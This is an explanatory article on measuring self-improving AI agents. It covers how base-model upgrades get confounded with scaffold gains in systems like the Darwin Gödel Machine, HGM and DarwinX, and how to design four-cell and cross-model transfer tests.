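# Base model changes and cross-model transfer tests in claims that AI agents improved themselves

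## Self-improving agents and the model underneath them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It sends the model a description of the task, runs whatever command the model writes back, returns the result, and repeats this until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a time limit. The language model, with its weights fixed, is the *base model*. Everything around it is the *scaffold*: the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory that carries information between steps, and the control code that handles errors, retries and stopping. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a harness.

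A scaffold is mostly text and ordinary code, both of which language models can write, so an agent can modify its own scaffold. It can rewrite a prompt, add a tool or change the control code, then run a benchmark to see whether the new version solves more tasks. When the score goes up, developers call this self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, and sorts methods by which of the two changes. Some methods retrain the model. Agents that rewrite their own code change only Σ, which is usually faster and easier to undo than retraining.

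An improvement run starts from a *seed scaffold*, often a deliberately plain one that people wrote. It ends by selecting an *evolved scaffold*, usually the version with the highest score.

### The score belongs to the pair

An agent's benchmark score measures its base model and its scaffold, or harness, together. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together". S(m, h) is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves when base model m runs inside scaffold h. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write this score as B(M, H) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Models sample their output at random, so scores vary somewhat between runs of the same pair, and S(m, h) stands for the average that many runs would approach.

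Three coding benchmarks come up often. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-checked problems from the issue trackers of 12 open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most call for a solution in a single file. In Terminal-Bench, the agent gets an English instruction, such as to build a Linux kernel from source, and a sandboxed command line, and hidden tests check the result.

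OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks and their solutions had ended up in training data. A newer base model may therefore solve more of the tasks partly because it has seen them before.

Agents that use the same model can score very differently depending on their scaffold. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that all use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 79.8% in the ForgeCode scaffold. A leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, but the range is still 17 points without the top entry. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved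 the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

The model matters at least as much as the scaffold when the comparison spans a generation or two. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the same scaffold, SWE-agent with tools, scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scaffolds often account for more of the variation in scores than models do, but they restrict the claim to long tasks and to frontier models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models in one standard scaffold differed by only 4.9 points, while changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. The restriction to similar models matters because including a two-year-old model could easily make the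 difference between models larger than the difference between scaffolds.

There is a further complication, and it is the reason for writing S(m, h) rather than adding up a "model score" and a "scaffold score". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four models with four scaffolds and ran every pair four times on the same tasks. Here are two of the models in two of the scaffolds, on 45 SWE-bench tasks, in percent solved:

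| Base model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | −3.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | +32.2 |

If the score were a sum, S(m, h) = a(m) + b(h), a change of scaffold would add the same amount for every model, and the two numbers in the last column would be equal apart from noise. But the change that doubled MiniMax's score did not improve DeepSeek's. With 45 tasks, each task is worth 2.2 points, so DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is two or three tasks and could be luck, while MiniMax's lead in OpenCode is about fourteen tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, similarly reports that neither scaffold was consistently better across four models that ran in both Claude Code and Codex.

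### One improvement loop, step by step

The best-known agent of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. "Darwin" refers to its archive, a growing population of scaffolds.

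The seed scaffold gives the model just a prompt and two tools: a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files.

1. **Pick a parent.** At the start the archive holds only the seed. Later the DGM draws parents at random, with odds that rise with a scaffold's score and fall with the number of working children it already has. A scaffold that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))). By this formula a scaffold that solves 50% and has nine children has about the same chance as a childless one that solves 20%.

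2. **Read the failures.** OpenAI's o1 model receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and phrases it as a feature request.

3. **Edit the scaffold.** The parent agent takes the feature request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. The result is a child.

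4. **Score the child.** Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 140 further tasks, 200 in total. On Polyglot, only children above 40% on the first 10 tasks get the next 50, and the scoring stops there.

5. **Keep or discard.** The DGM discards a child that does not run or has lost the ability to edit code. It keeps all the others, including those that score below their parents.

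Each experiment ran for 80 iterations and produced one child per iteration. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code.

The rule in step 5 can keep changes that don't raise the score. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best SWE-bench scaffold, at iterations 4 and 56, because they did worse than their parents. A greedy variant that always branched from the current best agent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, while the full DGM reached 50.0%. The agent isn't allowed to change the archive. In the released *Darwin Gödel Machine* code, the loop starts from a separate file, DGM_outer.py, the seed agent's main code is in coding_agent.py, and the agent edits only its own code.

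Money explains the staged scoring. A single 60-task evaluation on SWE-bench cost about $350, and the whole SWE-bench run about $22,000 and two weeks.

Over the 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified ("SWE-bench" in the paper) rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% when the authors ran the seed and the winner on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figures are more reliable because when a search picks its winner by score on a few dozen tasks, that score includes any luck the winner had on them. The 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, since it also comes from tasks that guided the search.

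The edits are sensible and fairly ordinary. Several concern the file editor, including one that lets the model view a chosen range of lines. Another replaces the overwrite command with one that swaps a single exact piece of text for another, and returns an error unless that text appears exactly once. A different series of edits changed how the agent approaches a task. The first added a check that rejects an empty fix, or one that touches only test files, and makes the agent try again. A later edit made the agent produce up to three candidate fixes, run the project's existing tests on each, and submit the best, with a further model call to break ties. Part of the gain from this edit comes from using more computation per task.

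### Who solves and who rewrites

A run in which an agent "improves itself" has at least two jobs for a base model, and different models can do them. The *solving model* attempts the benchmark tasks; some papers call it the executor. The *modifying model* writes the changes to the scaffold; some papers call it the proposer or the optimizer. The m in S(m, h) is always the solving model. The modifying model affects the score only through the h it produces.

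In the DGM's SWE-bench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, both wrote the changes to the agent and solved the tasks. In the Polyglot experiment it wrote the changes, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose o3-mini for speed and to avoid the rate limits on Claude. It was also far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks. One line in the Polyglot agent's code selects the OpenAI model for benchmark tasks and the Claude model when the agent works on itself. OpenAI's o1 diagnosed the failures in both experiments, so the Polyglot run used three models from two companies, and o3-mini, the model whose score rose, wrote none of the changes.

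This leaves only the scaffold as the "self". A child agent with a better file editor uses that editor to modify its own code. To measure how much this contributes, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the seed agent made all the modifications, so improvements never fed back into later modifications. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full DGM. So 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench came without this feedback. It is harder to be sure that the feedback produced the other 11, because single runs of such a search can differ by luck, though three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot stayed close together, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

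### Two questions about any reported gain

A self-improvement claim must be supported by the gain S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀), where S is the score, h₀ is the seed scaffold, h₁ is the evolved scaffold, and m is the same model in both terms.

If a team starts with model m and scaffold h₀ but reports its final result with a newer model m′ and a revised scaffold h₁, the difference it reports is S(m′, h₁) − S(m, h₀), which doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. This is an easy mistake to make because new models arrive often and bring large gains. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to above 80% in a year. A developer who moved to each new release during that year would have seen scores rise steeply even if every edit to the scaffold had been worthless. The DGM experiments avoid this problem by design, since each kept its solving model frozen throughout.

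The evolved scaffold's gain on another model m′ is S(m′, h₁) − S(m′, h₀). Keeping the model frozen during the run does not establish this gain, because the loop edits the scaffold in response to one model's failures. For example, a check that catches empty fixes helps only models that submit them. Gorinova and colleagues add that a model may have been trained on particular conventions for using tools, so a scaffold can suit it or clash with it from the start. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other models into their evolved scaffolds, the gains ranged from about one point to about forty. Transfer matters to anyone who plans to use an evolved scaffold, because a newer model will soon replace the one it evolved on.

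## Separating a model upgrade from a scaffold gain

Ren and colleagues' definition of scaffold improvement requires the model to stay fixed. Developers can break that condition in several ways, sometimes without knowing it.

### How the model changes

The simplest way for a model upgrade to get mixed with a scaffold gain is for a new run to start on a newer model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a successor to the DGM, chooses which scaffold to modify next by pooling each scaffold's score with those of its descendants, rather than using its own score alone. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reuses the DGM's seed scaffold with minor changes, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solving the SWE-bench tasks instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The DGM's seed scored 20.0%, while the HGM's scored 40% before any self-modification, on the 60 tasks that the DGM uses to screen its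 children. The task sets differ a little, but the new model raised the starting score by roughly two thirds of the DGM's gain over its whole run.

Wang and colleagues properly controlled for the model change by re-running the DGM on the new models, from the same seed and with the same budget of 800 task evaluations. HGM reached 56.7% and the re-run DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. Comparing HGM with the DGM's published 50.0% would double that lead. Readers can easily make such comparisons when a paper lists earlier results together. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0% for the DGM, 56.7% for HGM, and 78.3% for a later system by Liu and colleagues that used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It notes that the models differ, but the rise from 50.0% to 78.3% still looks like progress in self-improvement, even though an unknown part of it comes from better models.

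A developer can also switch models during a run, for example because a better one comes out. No published write-up appears to document such a switch, but one could easily go unnoticed if the write-up names only one model.

Sometimes the provider switches the model. Developers use dated names, such as 03-25 for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, to keep the model fixed. On 6 May 2025, Google released a successor with stronger coding, and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced that 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Any improvement loop that was calling 03-25 that day got the stronger coding model under the old name.

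In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) every hour for more than four months to measure how often they changed. They detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. Their method also detects changes in hardware and serving software, so not every detection is a new model. If changes occur at random, these rates imply a 3% to 8% chance of a change occurring during a two-week run like the DGM's.

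Other systems change the modifying model on purpose. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), a program-search system from Sakana AI, draws the model for each edit from a pool. After each generation, it shifts the odds towards the models whose edits helped most. A model's reward is e^(r − r_b) − 1 if its edit raises the score from a baseline r_b to r, and zero otherwise, so one large jump counts for more than several small ones. *MadEvolve* (2026) uses a similar scheme to evolve programs for cosmology.

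When Lange and colleagues evolved a scaffold for competition mathematics, they used the same solving model throughout (OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano), so the shifting mix of models writing the edits could not raise the score directly. But it does make the gains harder to attribute, since late edits may be better because a better model wrote them, not because the loop has learned anything. A shifting mix of *solving* models would be worse because it would change the scores directly, though there seems to be no published case of that.

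Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks, affects the score but doesn't change the weights. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic cut the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because at high effort the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had found only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Users soon complained, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. An improvement loop that ran inside Claude Code on default settings would have run with a weaker solving model for almost five weeks.

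It is simplest to count effort as part of the model, so GPT-5.5 at high effort and GPT-5.5 at medium effort are two different values of m. But if the loop can edit the effort setting, the setting belongs to the scaffold, and some of the gain is test-time scaling, a higher score from more computation per task.

A team can also keep its solving model fixed during the search, then report the winning agent's score on a stronger model. Wang and colleagues did this with HGM, as did Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *DarwinX*, a paper on a Salesforce system.

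### The four-cell comparison

To separate the two effects, a team needs the scores of both scaffolds on both models. Here is a constructed example, in percent of tasks solved:

| | Seed scaffold h₀ | Evolved scaffold h₁ | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model m | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| New model m′ | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Model gain | +20 | +10 | |

The headline gain is S(m′, h₁) − S(m, h₀) = 55 − 30 = 25 points. There are two ways to get from the first score to the last. If the scaffold changes first,

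25 = [S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀)] + [S(m′, h₁) − S(m, h₁)] = 15 + 10,

and the scaffold accounts for 15 points and the model for 10. If the model changes first,

25 = [S(m′, h₀) − S(m, h₀)] + [S(m′, h₁) − S(m′, h₀)] = 20 + 5,

and now the model accounts for 20 points and the scaffold for only 5. The two accounts disagree because of the interaction, which is the scaffold's gain on the new model minus its gain on the old one:

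I = [S(m′, h₁) − S(m′, h₀)] − [S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀)] = 5 − 15 = −10.

If the seed had scored 40 on the new model, the interaction would be zero and the order wouldn't matter.

A negative interaction often means that the new model already does some of what the edits were meant to do. For example, an evolved scaffold might raise the old model's score by rejecting empty fixes. A new model that never submits an empty fix gets those points without the check.

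Which number to quote depends on the claim. The loop improved the agent by 15 points with its original model. For deploying the agent on the new model, the relevant number is the *transfer gain* of 5 points. Averaging over the two orders of changing the scaffold and model gives the scaffold (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points and the model (20 + 10)/2 = 15, which add up to 25. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a reasonable answer if someone insists on a single split, but the scaffold doesn't add 10 points on either model.

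*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, uses definitions that lead to the same split. A model's effect is its mean score across scaffolds minus the overall mean, and a scaffold's effect is defined the same way across models. The interaction is what remains of each cell's score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. In the example, the overall mean is 45. The two models average 37.5 and 52.5, 15 points apart, and the two scaffolds average 40 and 50, 10 points apart. The interaction, which is −10 by the formula above, is +2.5 in two cells and −2.5 in the other two under these definitions, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows.

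Part of a negative interaction can come from the percentage scale, because a strong model leaves fewer failures to fix. Comparing odds is a rough way to check for this. In this example, the evolved scaffold takes the old model from 30% to 45%, which multiplies its odds of solving a task by 1.9. The same factor would take the new model from 50% to about 66%, but it only reached 55%, so the scaffold helps the new model less in both percentage points and odds.

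The interaction between model and scaffold is usually smaller than the effect of the model alone, but it can be large for particular pairs. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated that the model accounted for 81% of the variance in coding agents' ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pair for 5%. The estimate covers models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result (53%) in a scaffold from the company EPAM, while GPT-4o had one of its worst there (26%, against 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds).

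The same analysis on all 166 runs put the scaffold's share at 38%, but *Model or Scaffold?* warns against trusting this figure. Of the models, 93 ran in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds ran with only one model. For most runs, the two effects therefore can't be separated using the data, and the split depends mostly on the statistical prior. A comparison missing one model-scaffold combination has the same problem on a small scale.

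A missing cell can't be filled with a typical model effect, because there isn't one. On the scientific problems of *DeltaScience* (2026), changing the scaffold under a fixed model made a difference of 11.0 points, about twice as much as either of two model swaps (5.1 and 6.0 points). The gap between the same two models can also vary by scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in each of three scaffolds and by three tasks in a fourth. These differences are tiny and could be noise, but they don't support a constant offset.

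Anthropic's report on Claude Code describes a case in which this comparison exposed a harmful prompt edit. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that, among other things, limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the line, and Anthropic shipped it with the new model on 16 April 2026, so users who upgraded got both changes at once. Anthropic later tested removing the line on a broader set of evaluations, using both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In one evaluation, the line caused a 3% drop for each model. The edit was therefore harmful on its own, with an interaction of about zero, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

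### What a mid-run upgrade does to selection

An improvement loop chooses between scaffolds by comparing their scores. After a mid-run upgrade, it compares parents scored with the old model to children scored with the new one. Using the numbers from the example, suppose the upgrade comes while the seed is the parent, and the child's only edit is a reworded comment in the code. The child scores 50, because the new model scores 50 with the seed scaffold, and the log shows a rise from 30 to 50. The loop accepts a useless edit as a 20-point improvement. It would also accept a harmful edit that lowered the score by less than 20 points.

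In a loop that keeps only the current best scaffold, this mostly happens once. As soon as a child with a new-model score becomes the parent, later comparisons are fair again, although the bad edit stays in the code. An archive is more vulnerable because the old scores stay in use. The improved scaffold still has its old-model score of 45%, so the DGM's formula for drawing parents gives it a weight of 0.38 if it has no children yet. The seed with the reworded comment, at 50%, has a weight of 0.50. On the new model the improved scaffold would score 55%, so the DGM would now be more likely to pick the worse of the two as a parent. If the run ended there, it would also select the worse one as the winner, and its developers would report a 20-point gain from an edit that did nothing.

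HGM's pooled scores have the same weakness. In their theoretical analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that trials are repeatable, meaning that a scaffold's expected result on a task does not depend on when it is evaluated. A model upgrade violates that assumption. If a scaffold solves 6 of 20 tasks before the upgrade and 10 of 20 after it, HGM pools them into 16 of 40, or 40%, although the scaffold's success rate was 30% with the old model and 50% with the new one. Lineages that happen to get more of their evaluations after the upgrade look more promising than they are.

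DarwinX has a stricter acceptance rule, but it wouldn't catch a model upgrade. It compares a child with its parent task by task and admits the child if the net change in solve rates is positive and total losses stay within a small tolerance. It then re-tests the child with more attempts and checks that it still solves what its lineage could solve. The re-test catches children that were lucky, but a child that scored higher because of a better model would score higher again. DarwinX also ranks potential parents by the gains their lineage has accumulated, so the false gain would count towards the ranking of all that child's later descendants.

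A drop in the model's performance makes useful scaffold edits look like failures, so a loop that keeps only improvements discards them. This can happen when a provider switches to a compressed version of the model without announcing it, or when the default effort setting falls from high to medium.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to pin a dated version of the model and store that version and the effort setting with every score. But a provider can redirect a dated name to another version, as Google did with 03-25, and dated versions can be short-lived. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a user reports an email saying that 05-06 would be discontinued on 19 June 2025, about six weeks after its release. A reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, confirms that Google redirected 05-06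 too. A team that downloads open weights and serves them itself avoids this problem, but it has to pay for the hardware and can't use closed models.

Checking for silent model changes costs very little. The test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" to the model, asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities the API returns for the most likely tokens. Because these vary between requests, the test averages them over repeated requests from an earlier and a later period, then shuffles the two groups to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the test needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)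 also aims at a cheap test, for ordinary users with black-box access to an API.

After a model change, the team has to run the seed and the current best scaffold on the new model to fill in the four cells. At the DGM's price of about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, this would cost about $700. To make the parents in the archive comparable again, the team has to re-score all of them. It can't just add the seed's gain to every old score, because in the example the new model adds 20 points to the seed but only 10 to the evolved scaffold. The DGM's archive ended with the seed and 41 working children, so re-scoring it near the end of the run would have cost about $14,700, two thirds of the price of the whole run.

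A parallel run that stays on the old model shows how far the loop would have got without the upgrade. This roughly doubles the cost of the rest of the search and works only while the provider still serves the old model. With only one run on each model, the results can also differ by chance, so a small gap is weak evidence of the upgrade's effect.

Most teams would do better to finish the search on the old model and try the new one afterwards. The model change then can't affect which scaffold is selected, and four final scores, for the original and selected scaffolds on each model, are enough to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold.

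### HGM and DarwinX, cell by cell

The HGM paper has such a final switch. The DarwinX paper probably does too, with a doubt about its last cell. Each gives three of the four cells, and the missing one is the same in both:

| Cell | HGM on SWE-bench Lite | DarwinX on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, old model | 44.0 (GPT-5 mini) | 75.5 (GPT-5.5, default effort) |
| Evolved, old model | 49.0 (GPT-5 mini) | 83.2 (GPT-5.5, high effort) |
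| Seed, new model | missing | missing |
| Evolved, new model | 57.3 (GPT-5) | 84.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort) |

The HGM scores come from a larger experiment than the 60-task one. Wang and colleagues started from an even plainer seed, which had only a command line, and used 8,000 task evaluations on the full SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini as the solving model, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the winning scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in SWE-bench Verified. Again with GPT-5 mini, it beat the seed by 5.0 points overall and by 5.3 points (34.8% to 40.1%) on the tasks that were not part of the search. This is good evidence of a modest scaffold gain on the model used in the search.

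The abstract describes the GPT-5 result as human-level performance. The score rises by 13.3 points from the seed on GPT-5 mini to the evolved scaffold on GPT-5. If the scaffold is changed first, it accounts for 5.0 of those points and the model for 8.3. Calculating the split with the model changed first requires the seed's score on GPT-5, which is missing. A score of 52.3% would mean that the scaffold's gain carried over in full, and 57.3% would mean that it vanished. Wang and colleagues conclude that HGM's design principles "transfer robustly across backbone scales", but the three scores they report are compatible with either outcome. Testing the seed on GPT-5 would have taken 300 evaluations, compared with 8,000 for the search, though on a more expensive model.

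The human-level claim compares agents that use different models. The best human-designed entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 56.7%, two tasks behind HGM's agent with GPT-5. When both scaffolds used GPT-5 mini, HGM's led by four tasks, 49.0% to 47.6%. GPT-5 wrote the edits in the 60-task experiment. If it also wrote them in the larger run, the "new" model in the final test was the one that had written the scaffold.

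Zhang, Dai and colleagues separate the two models' results more carefully. They evolved the scaffold of Monet, Salesforce's in-house agent, and treat same-model comparisons as their main evidence, listing the score on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol separately. The same-model gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 7.7 points, but the seed scaffold ran at default effort and the evolved one at high effort. They argue that effort can't explain the gain, since a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2 scored only 78.0% with GPT-5.5 at a still higher setting. This is some evidence for their claim, but scaffolds may respond differently to effort, and the direct test would be to run Monet's seed scaffold at high effort. The search also optimized the scaffold on the same 89 tasks used for the final score.

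The nearest comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own agent, which scored 81.8% at the same effort setting, 2.9 points below DarwinX's 84.7%. That result can't substitute for the seed's missing score, because on GPT-5.5 Monet's seed scored 7.6 points below OpenAI's Codex, which reached 83.1%, though at a higher effort setting. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the scaffold run on GPT-5.6 Sol was evolved on GPT-5.5 or came from a further search. If it came from a further search, the 84.7% is not a transfer result.

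On TerminalWorld, another benchmark in the paper, Zhang, Dai and colleagues ran the evolution separately on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which produced two different scaffolds. On 41 tasks that the search hadn't seen, Monet went from 25 to 28 solved with Opus and from 20 to 23 with GPT-5.5. Because the scaffolds differ, these scores don't fill all four cells, and the equal gains don't show that the interaction is zero or that a scaffold transfers between models. They are some evidence, though weak, that the evolution procedure works on both models. Three of the seed's failures on GPT-5.5 were infrastructure errors, so the gain there could be zero, and the paper's own significance test for the Opus pair gives p = 0.45.

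The paper clearly changes the model in one test, though it presents this as a change of benchmark. The best Terminal-Bench scaffold came from the search on GPT-5.5. Run unchanged with Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, it scored 84.2%. The 80.8% reference score comes from a different scaffold, not Monet's seed, so the 3.4-point difference isn't a transfer gain.

The largest same-model gain is on WebArena-Infinity, a set of browser tasks, where Monet with GPT-5.5 went from 43.5% to 93.0% on 1,260 tasks not used in the search. That gain is too large to be noise. But Monet began as a coding agent and was initially much worse at browser tasks than the standard Browser Use scaffold, which scored 86.1% with the same model. Without this benchmark, the average gain reported in the abstract would fall from about 17 points to about 6.

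## How to run a cross-model transfer test

The HGM and DarwinX papers both leave out the seed's score on the new model. A transfer test measures that score. A team freezes the scaffold that its search produced, then runs both the scaffold and the seed on a model that the search did not use.

### Freezing the scaffold

The team has to freeze the agent's memory as well as its code. Many scaffolds keep notes between tasks, and an agent that keeps writing notes during the test is still adapting to the new model, so the team has to restore the same memory before every task. It also has to check that every model call goes to the target model. The DGM's tie-breaking edit, for instance, adds a model call, and if that call still went to the source model, the result would reflect a mixture of two models. The team can make only the edits needed to connect the target model, such as changing the model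 name and API format, and it has to make the same edits to the seed.

The team should decide which scaffold to test before seeing any score from a target model. Trying ten scaffolds from the archive on the target and reporting the best would just be another round of search.

The transfer test should also keep the benchmark the same. *Bad Genius* (2026) evolved scaffolds with GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of office questions, froze them, and ran them with GPT-5.4 on 150 questions from a different benchmark. The main scaffold's score differed from the seed's by 0.00 points, with an interval from −3.33 to 3.07. This rules out a large loss, but it can't show whether the edits stopped helping because of the new model or the new questions.

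### Choosing the target models

Testing the scaffold on a newer model from the same family shows whether it will still work after the next upgrade, which is what most users want to know. This test is lenient, though, because models from one company tend to share habits, such as a preferred format for editing files. Testing on a model from another family shows whether the edits depend on those habits. Tests on a weaker model show whether the scaffold needs abilities that the model lacks, such as following long instructions over many steps, and tests on a stronger one show whether the edits still help once the model makes fewer of the mistakes they correct.

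A team that can test only two target models should probably choose a newer model from the source model's family and a model from another family whose seed score is close to the source model's. If the gain disappears on the second model, the similar seed scores make it easier to attribute the loss to poor fit rather than to a difference in strength.

If the team has run the search on two models, it can test transfer in both directions by giving each model's final scaffold to the other. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) does this, with four attempts at every task.

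### Running both scaffolds

Both scaffolds need the same limits on time, steps and tokens, and the same effort setting. *TransHarness* (2026) fixes the model settings, tools, environment and execution limits whenever it compares a seed with an evolved scaffold. Even with equal limits, a search on a fast model may produce a workflow that barely fits the time limit, and a slower model then runs out of time. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which evolved a scaffold on GPT-5.4 and tested it on five other models, lists this dependence on the time limit as a hazard. If many runs on the target model time out, repeating the comparison with a longer limit for both scaffolds will show whether time was the problem.

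Even with equal limits, an evolved scaffold may use far more of its allowance than the seed does, so the team should record the tokens and cost of every run.

The two scaffolds should also run at about the same time. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved travel-planning scaffolds on small Qwen models that they served themselves. Even so, the score of one unchanged configuration could differ by up to 5 points from one night to another, so they mostly compared scores from the same machine and night. A seed score copied from an earlier paper or month has this problem and possibly others.

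Finally, some of the test tasks should be new to the search, because a scaffold that brings no gain on new tasks even with its source model has no gain to transfer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the average over three models was the same, 63.2%, with the seed scaffold and with the evolved ones.

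### Native scaffolds, warm starts and cold starts

The evolved scaffold may add nothing on the target model because it doesn't suit that model, or because no scaffold would have helped. Testers can distinguish these cases by running the same search on the target model itself and comparing the result, called a *native scaffold*, with the evolved one.

*Reinforcement Building* (2026) evolved scaffolds for repairing security flaws and compared those transferred from another model with native ones, evolved on the model being tested. On Gemma-4-31B, a transferred scaffold added 24.5 points and the native one added 32.2, so about three quarters of the available gain carried over. GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.2 points with a transferred scaffold but gained 32.2 with its own, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the loss. During the search on GPT-OSS-120B, the model kept corrupting files with multi-line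 edits on the command line, and the search added a patch tool that suited it better.

Native gains alone do not show that models need different scaffolds, because one good scaffold might suit them all. *MoHA* (Chao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility with a shared scaffold, adapted to evidence pooled from all the models. Its agents answer questions about long videos. With GPT-5.5 as the planning model, accuracy on the Video-MME benchmark was 71.7% with the seed, 77.2% with the shared scaffold and 77.9% with the native one, so the shared scaffold gave most of the gain. With Qwen3.5-27B, the shared scaffold made almost no difference (64.0% before, 63.9% after), but the native one added at least 6.2 points. One reason may be that the two models need different components, since adding a verification step helped Qwen3.5-27B and hurt the other two planning models.

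A native scaffold is expensive because it requires a second search. That search must use the same budget and modifying model as the first. Otherwise, the native scaffold may be better only because its search had a larger budget or a better model wrote it.

An option that takes less compute is to run only a few rounds of evolution on the target model. A *warm start* begins from the evolved scaffold, and a *cold start* begins from the seed. If the warm start is still ahead after the same number of rounds, the old scaffold was a useful starting point, even if it added little while frozen. If the cold start catches up, the old scaffold saved some time at most. If the cold start overtakes it, the old edits probably hindered progress on the target model.

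*VERSE* (2026) tests its scaffolds frozen, then adapts them for two rounds. The order matters because adaptation uses feedback from the target model, so the adapted scaffold's score no longer measures transfer of the original. The comparison also needs several runs of each kind. *Hyperagents* (2026) made a similar comparison between kinds of task rather than models. It continued a search for 200 iterations, starting from agents evolved on other tasks. Those runs ended with a higher median score than runs that started from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

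### Transfer gain and transfer ratio

Write T for the *transfer gain*, S(m′, h₁) − S(m′, h₀), where m′ is the target model. The *transfer ratio* divides it by the gain on the source model m:

R = T / [S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀)].

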